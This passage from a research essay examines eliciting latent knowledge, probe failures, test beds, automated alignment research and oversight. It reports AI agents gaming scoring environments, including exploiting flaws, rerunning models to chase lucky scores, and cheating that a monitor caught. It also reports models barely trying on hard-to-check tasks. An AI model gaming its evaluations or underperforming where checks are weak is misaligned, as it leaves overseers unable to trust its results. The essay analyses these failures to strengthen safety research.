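A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy questions gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance. This weighting combines both remedies. Another test used the single probe that learns from both the CCS loss and the easy labels.

| Test | What helped | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Ensembles of principal components | All the other methods |
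| Civil Comments | Bootstrapped prompting | Ensembles and easy labels |
| Mostly safe shell commands | Easy labels alone, with the larger model | Ensembles, and easy labels combined with unlabelled commands |
| Maths and political claims | None | All, including ensembles weighted by easy labels |

On the shell commands, the combined methods did worse than easy labels alone. Adding unlabelled examples should have given the probe more information about the task, but almost all of them were safe, which apparently made the probe worse. On maths and politics, an ensemble weighted by easy labels ranked the maths solutions poorly. Rescaling the probes so that none could dominate an ensemble worsened results on the maths problems with the professor's opinion.

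Easy labels can rule out a distraction only if the distraction gives wrong answers to the easy questions. A probe for political leaning should get little weight because it can't determine whether 7 is larger than 5, but easy labels can't rule out a probe for what educated people believe, which would get every such question right. Easy labels may also pick out a kind of truth that doesn't extend to the cases that matter. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on four ordinary kinds of true and false statements worked on one another's data, but none worked on lies that a model told to agree with a user.

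### Which failures would carry over to superhuman questions

The 2026 tests cover only two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both far weaker than current ones. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that could work through the problem would need the professor's opinion less. The study also left out weak-to-strong training and every method that fine-tunes the model. It replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which takes less compute, so ICM itself was not tested. The study also did not consider models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

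These limits make the exact numbers a poor guide to future models. But the tests were too generous in one respect, because the researchers used reference answers to choose the layer and sign of the probes, which real users couldn't do. The failures also have different causes, some of which seem much more likely to persist than others.

Competition from human beliefs is the problem most likely to carry over to superhuman questions. The training text contains what people think about such a question but may not contain the answer, which gives the human view an advantage. The professor in the maths test was right half the time and spoke only about the problem at hand, whereas a widespread human belief would be part of a large body of consistent writing. That could make the belief more salient and harder to tell from truth. Because the model would have learned the belief in training, deleting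 opinions from the prompt would not remove it.

There is some evidence that models represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they did not. The probe's direction was almost at right angles to that of a probe for truth. If this also holds for present-day beliefs, a good enough method could tell the two apart. But it also means that an unsupervised method could find the feature for human belief instead of the one for truth. The paper cautions that its truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is, and not what the model believes. Both probes also rely on falsehoods that people have since recognised, and no one can supply such examples for errors that people still believe.

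Distractions such as odd words, punctuation and tense should matter much less. Punctuation and tense had small effects in the maths test. "Banana" and "Shed" did far more damage in the film reviews, but they were deliberately extreme. People can also see and remove such distractions without knowing the answers. The emotional tone of COPA's answers and the length of the shell commands are more troubling, because they are already in the data.

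Imbalance will probably remain a problem for finding rare events, but not for every task. When comparing two answers, a researcher can put them in random order, so that "the first is better" is true about half the time. For single items, Canavan and colleagues suggest using zero-shot predictions to choose a roughly balanced training set. This would work badly when those predictions track a distracting feature. The maths result with only wrong solutions also shows that researchers can't yet rely on theory to predict when imbalance does harm.

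Overconfidence is likely to carry over too, and may do more harm. Some questions that people can't answer will also be beyond the model. If a method scores the model's guesses as confidently as its knowledge, a user can't tell them apart.

### Silent failure

The researchers found all these failures because they had reference answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use an unsupervised method could fail silently. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could test it on known cases of that kind, so it might appear to work until it failed catastrophically.

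A method can score well on its own measure of success and still find the wrong thing. A probe for "Banana" can have as low a CCS loss as a probe for truth, and labels for political leaning can be as coherent as labels for accuracy. Good results on ordinary benchmarks are also weak evidence, since the same methods did well on unmodified maths problems. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing on data that resembles the intended use, including its likely difficulties. They add that even a method that passed all their tests could meet another, unforeseen difficulty.

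Some checks need no reference answers. A user can train the method several times from different starting points, reword the prompt, or add an irrelevant opinion and see whether the answers change. If they do, something other than truth is affecting them. In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, for instance, the CCS probes split into two groups, which would have alerted a user to a competing feature. But when Alice stated her opinion outright, the probes mostly agreed with one another and with her.

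## Whether missing test beds hold back alignment research

A method that can fail silently is hard to improve, because researchers can't tell whether a change to it has helped. This suggests that progress on elicitation may depend more on good test beds than on new ideas. The argument has four steps:

1. New methods are becoming cheap, because AI agents can invent them and try them out.
2. When there are plenty of methods, progress mostly means choosing the good ones.
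3. Choosing them requires a score that people have reason to trust.
4. Nobody has such a score for superhuman knowledge.

The fourth step follows from the lack of reference answers. The first step had little direct support until April 2026, when Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did far better than two researchers on a problem closely related to elicitation.

### Nine agents and one score

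In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had the agents work on weak-to-strong training. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters), and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion). The teacher did better than chance but much worse than the student could. Both models are small, so each training run took less than two hours.

The researchers prepared three tasks, each with familiar and unfamiliar test questions.

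| Task | Source of training and familiar test questions | Source of unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better chat response | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking answers to maths problems | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 |
| Checking computer programs | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

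To get a human baseline on the chat task, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the teacher's labels, training only on its confident labels, unsupervised elicitation based on the student's zero-shot answers, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best PGR they reached, with the teacher's score as the baseline, was 0.23.

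Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each could train models, share findings and code with the others, and send predictions to a server that held the reference answers and returned a PGR. The researchers suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point to each agent. After five days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, using 800 hours of combined time at a cost of about $18,000. In a separate run without the different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

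One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS). It trains a CCS probe on each layer of the student, keeps the probe with the lowest loss, and chooses the sign that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. Earlier studies had often used reference answers to choose both the layer and the sign. The method then trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the teacher agree, and afterward adjusts it to give confident answers that stay the same when the two responses are swapped.

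The comparison was uneven, because nine agents can work far more hours than two people. But each agent-hour cost about $22, so the experiment still strongly supports the first step of the argument, at least for problems that already have a way to score results.

### How far the score could be trusted

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best score from many attempts, measured on the same questions used to select it.

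Results on other tasks are a better guide. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to maths and code, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task, but it improved the production score by only half a point, which was within the noise. It corrects the teacher's labels using the student's own preference between two responses, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect the preferences were weak because they had elicited them badly,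 making the model choose in a single token without reasoning first.

The agents also exploited flaws in the data and scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some of these tricks solved the maths or coding task without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and patched the environment, but the agents found new flaws. Testing on unfamiliar maths and coding questions did not expose the problem, because those questions contained the same patterns. A score that is reliable when two people use it for a week may therefore become unreliable when agents spend hundreds of hours trying to raise it.

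Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment research currently has more promising directions than people to pursue them. But they think automation is moving the bottleneck "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals" (evaluations). People also have to design the evaluations, so part of the shortage of test beds may be a shortage of researchers with time to build them.

They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would let people train agents to judge research that has no clear score. But before relying on those judgements, people would have to show that the solution works on such research, which is again a measurement problem.

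### Automated research and existing benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with harmful requests. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly trained a small open model for about half an hour at a time and scored it on three to five benchmarks.

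The total score was the geometric mean of the improvements, each measured as a share of the maximum possible. A method that achieved 64% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 4% on another would score 16%, compared with 34% under an ordinary average. If a method made no improvement on even one benchmark, its total score was zero. This made it harder for an agent to win by exploiting a single flawed test.

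For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of these 39 methods was among the reported results.

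The agents' best methods also beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had proposed ideas for. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figures are also inflated, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, this raised the early version's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

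Chen and colleagues chose these ten behaviours partly because public benchmarks already measure them. Without a benchmark, they write, automated researchers "have nothing to hill-climb against". They contrast the ten behaviours with eliciting latent knowledge, which they class as hard to supervise. They also give a safety reason, citing Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated research is dangerous when only fallible human judgement can catch its mistakes.

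As the bottleneck argument predicts, they applied automated research to problems that already had scores. But this doesn't show that a lack of test beds is the main obstacle to elicitation. They had other reasons for choosing these problems, and they write that researchers' time still limits progress even on these measurable failures. The April study had also automated work on a hard-to-supervise problem by using a small model in place of people. Automated research can evidently begin with an imperfect test bed, but people then have to judge how far its results apply to the real problem.

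### A reward that is wrong on purpose

Anthropic's 2025 research recommendations ask for a particular kind of test bed. It starts with a model and a correct reward, R*, and Anthropic describes four steps:

1. Introduce systematic errors into R* to produce a flawed reward, R.
2. Make sure the model understands the errors, for example by describing some of them in its prompt.
3. Train the model on R, perhaps with a technique meant to limit the damage, such as training only on cases where R is very likely to be right.
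4. Score the model against R*.

The second step makes this harder than most weak-to-strong experiments, in which the student can't easily predict its supervisor's errors.

Researchers could also use this design to test unsupervised elicitation. R would reward popular wrong answers until the model gave them reliably, and researchers would then check whether an unsupervised method could recover the correct ones. This test would resemble one that uses a quirky model in which Bob repeats real people's mistakes.

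People would still know the correct answers, and the errors might be simpler than the ones people make at the limits of their knowledge. But building such a test bed is possible in principle, since it requires no new theory or superhuman answer key. The obstacle in this case is labour, mainly the careful work of choosing the questions and recording people's mistakes.

### Theory as the missing part

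Even many good test beds would not settle whether methods that work on questions people can check also work on questions they can't. Some researchers think settling this requires theory. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and others launched a nonprofit called Resolution in June 2026. It criticises AI companies for relying on methods that work but have no principled account of when they will fail. Its founders want reasons to expect that AI models that behave well in situations people control will also behave well in situations people don't control.

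They also see theory as a way to make automated research more reliable. An agent's result would have to pass two filters, experiments and mathematical argument, and the founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the rest depends on hiring and the organisation's computing needs.

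*Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* summarises Irving's view that experiments on the best current models can only approximate superintelligence "from below". Resolution therefore plans to add scaled-down experiments and mathematical models that capture problems expected to arise above human level.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to replace some testing with calculation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) is a personal account of the plan. Researchers would monitor training to detect the structure a model acquires, and use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour. They would combine this estimate with a description of the inputs the model will receive to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even one that nobody has observed. Further training could then reduce that probability.

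If this worked for honesty, researchers might not need an answer key. But the calculation needs a precise definition of the failure, and "the program deletes the file" is much easier to define than "the model reports something other than what it believes". Finding a definition of the second was a large part of the goal of the original work on latent knowledge.

The case for theory is strongest when it comes to justifying extrapolation to questions nobody can check, since test beds are weakest there. But theory doesn't remove the need for test beds. Resolution expects its own theories and proofs to describe simplified cases, so further experiments could always add to the confidence they give. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem, for instance, doesn't establish how often real training produces an honest model, so experiments are needed to find out.

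Not everyone expects either approach to succeed. In an August 2026 debate transcribed in *Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (gustaf, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of alignment plans, said he expects aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving indicated strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, better test beds would be useful mainly for showing that methods don't work.

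### Better oversight

Alternatively, people should perhaps put more effort into judging AI systems' answers and less into unsupervised elicitation. If people with good tools could check superhuman answers, they could train models on them in the usual way.

Steinhardt proposes an oversight model that would learn from many experiments on another AI model and then answer questions about it, such as whether that model has a goal it would deny. Part of the training would reward correct answers on oversight tasks whose answers researchers have verified. Those tasks are test beds, and the oversight model could exploit their flaws as Anthropic's agents did. This approach therefore needs trustworthy answers at least as much as elicitation does, although its questions are about AI models, which researchers can alter and experiment on.

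Christiano, who co-wrote the founding report on latent knowledge, sees some value in better oversight but doesn't think it will be enough. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November, Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is a reason to work on several approaches at once, not to give test beds for elicitation special priority.

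Christiano also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. On that timescale, tests whose answers depend on future events, such as consistency checks on forecasts that resolve by 2028, would often finish too late. Test beds built from existing records would be more useful, even if they resemble the real problem less closely.

Osborne and Barez (2026) argue in *Flying blind into the AI age* that better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. Their argument supports the third step of the bottleneck argument, that people need scores they can trust, but it is about AI safety as a whole, not elicitation specifically.

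### Whether checkable questions are enough

Jiaxin Wen, who worked on ICM and on both of the automated studies, is more optimistic about current test beds. In an online comment, Wen distinguishes elicitation from scalable oversight and writes that unsupervised and weakly supervised methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime". Wen asks a critic whether methods discovered on one series of tasks would really fail to generalize to others. Wen also writes that some superhuman tasks have workarounds that provide objective answers. Predicting the results of AI research, which Wen has also studied, is one such task.

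If Wen is right, researchers could develop methods on many checkable tasks, confirm they work on new ones, and then use them where no answers exist. The August study offers some support, because methods that improved results on several benchmarks also improved results on a hidden one. The April results are less encouraging, since the methods carried over only partly to new tasks.

People could also obtain answer keys for all of these new tasks, so even consistent success would not show whether the methods work on questions that nobody can answer.

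Experience with current models is another reason for caution. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. This is an impression from using the models, and it concerns effort more than hidden knowledge. But it is what one would expect if habits learned on checkable tasks only partly carry over to other tasks.

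### When a test bed does more harm than good

A poor test bed could give people confidence in a method that doesn't work. Irving gives an example from research on debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. One side may present an obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning that contains an error neither side can locate. Irving thinks that later experiments on scalable oversight, whether or not they used debate, have been too underpowered to detect this problem. A good result in such an experiment is weak evidence that the problem wouldn't arise in real use.

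Irving, one of the leading advocates of theory, also wants better test beds. He responds by calling for more experiments with people and more datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments.

A calculation shows how the danger grows when methods are easy to produce. Suppose agents produce 100 methods whose true quality averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A test bed scores each method with an error that is independent of its quality, and the researchers choose the method with the highest score. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the average results for the chosen method are as follows.

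| Standard deviation of the test's error | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.15 on each of four unrelated test beds, averaged | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The very noisy test bed in the third row makes a mediocre method look excellent. It still helps researchers choose a method, because one picked at random would have an average quality of 0.50. The harm comes when researchers believe the 0.90 score and use the method on questions where nobody can see it fail.

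This changes if the errors favour worse methods. For example, if the answer key contains human mistakes, searching through more methods makes it more likely that the winner is one that imitates human judgement well. If this effect is strong enough, choosing a method at random would be better than using the test.

Several unrelated test beds help, as the last row shows, because a bad method is unlikely to benefit from the errors in all of them. But test beds whose answers all come from people are related, because people can share a misconception, and averaging their answer keys won't remove it.
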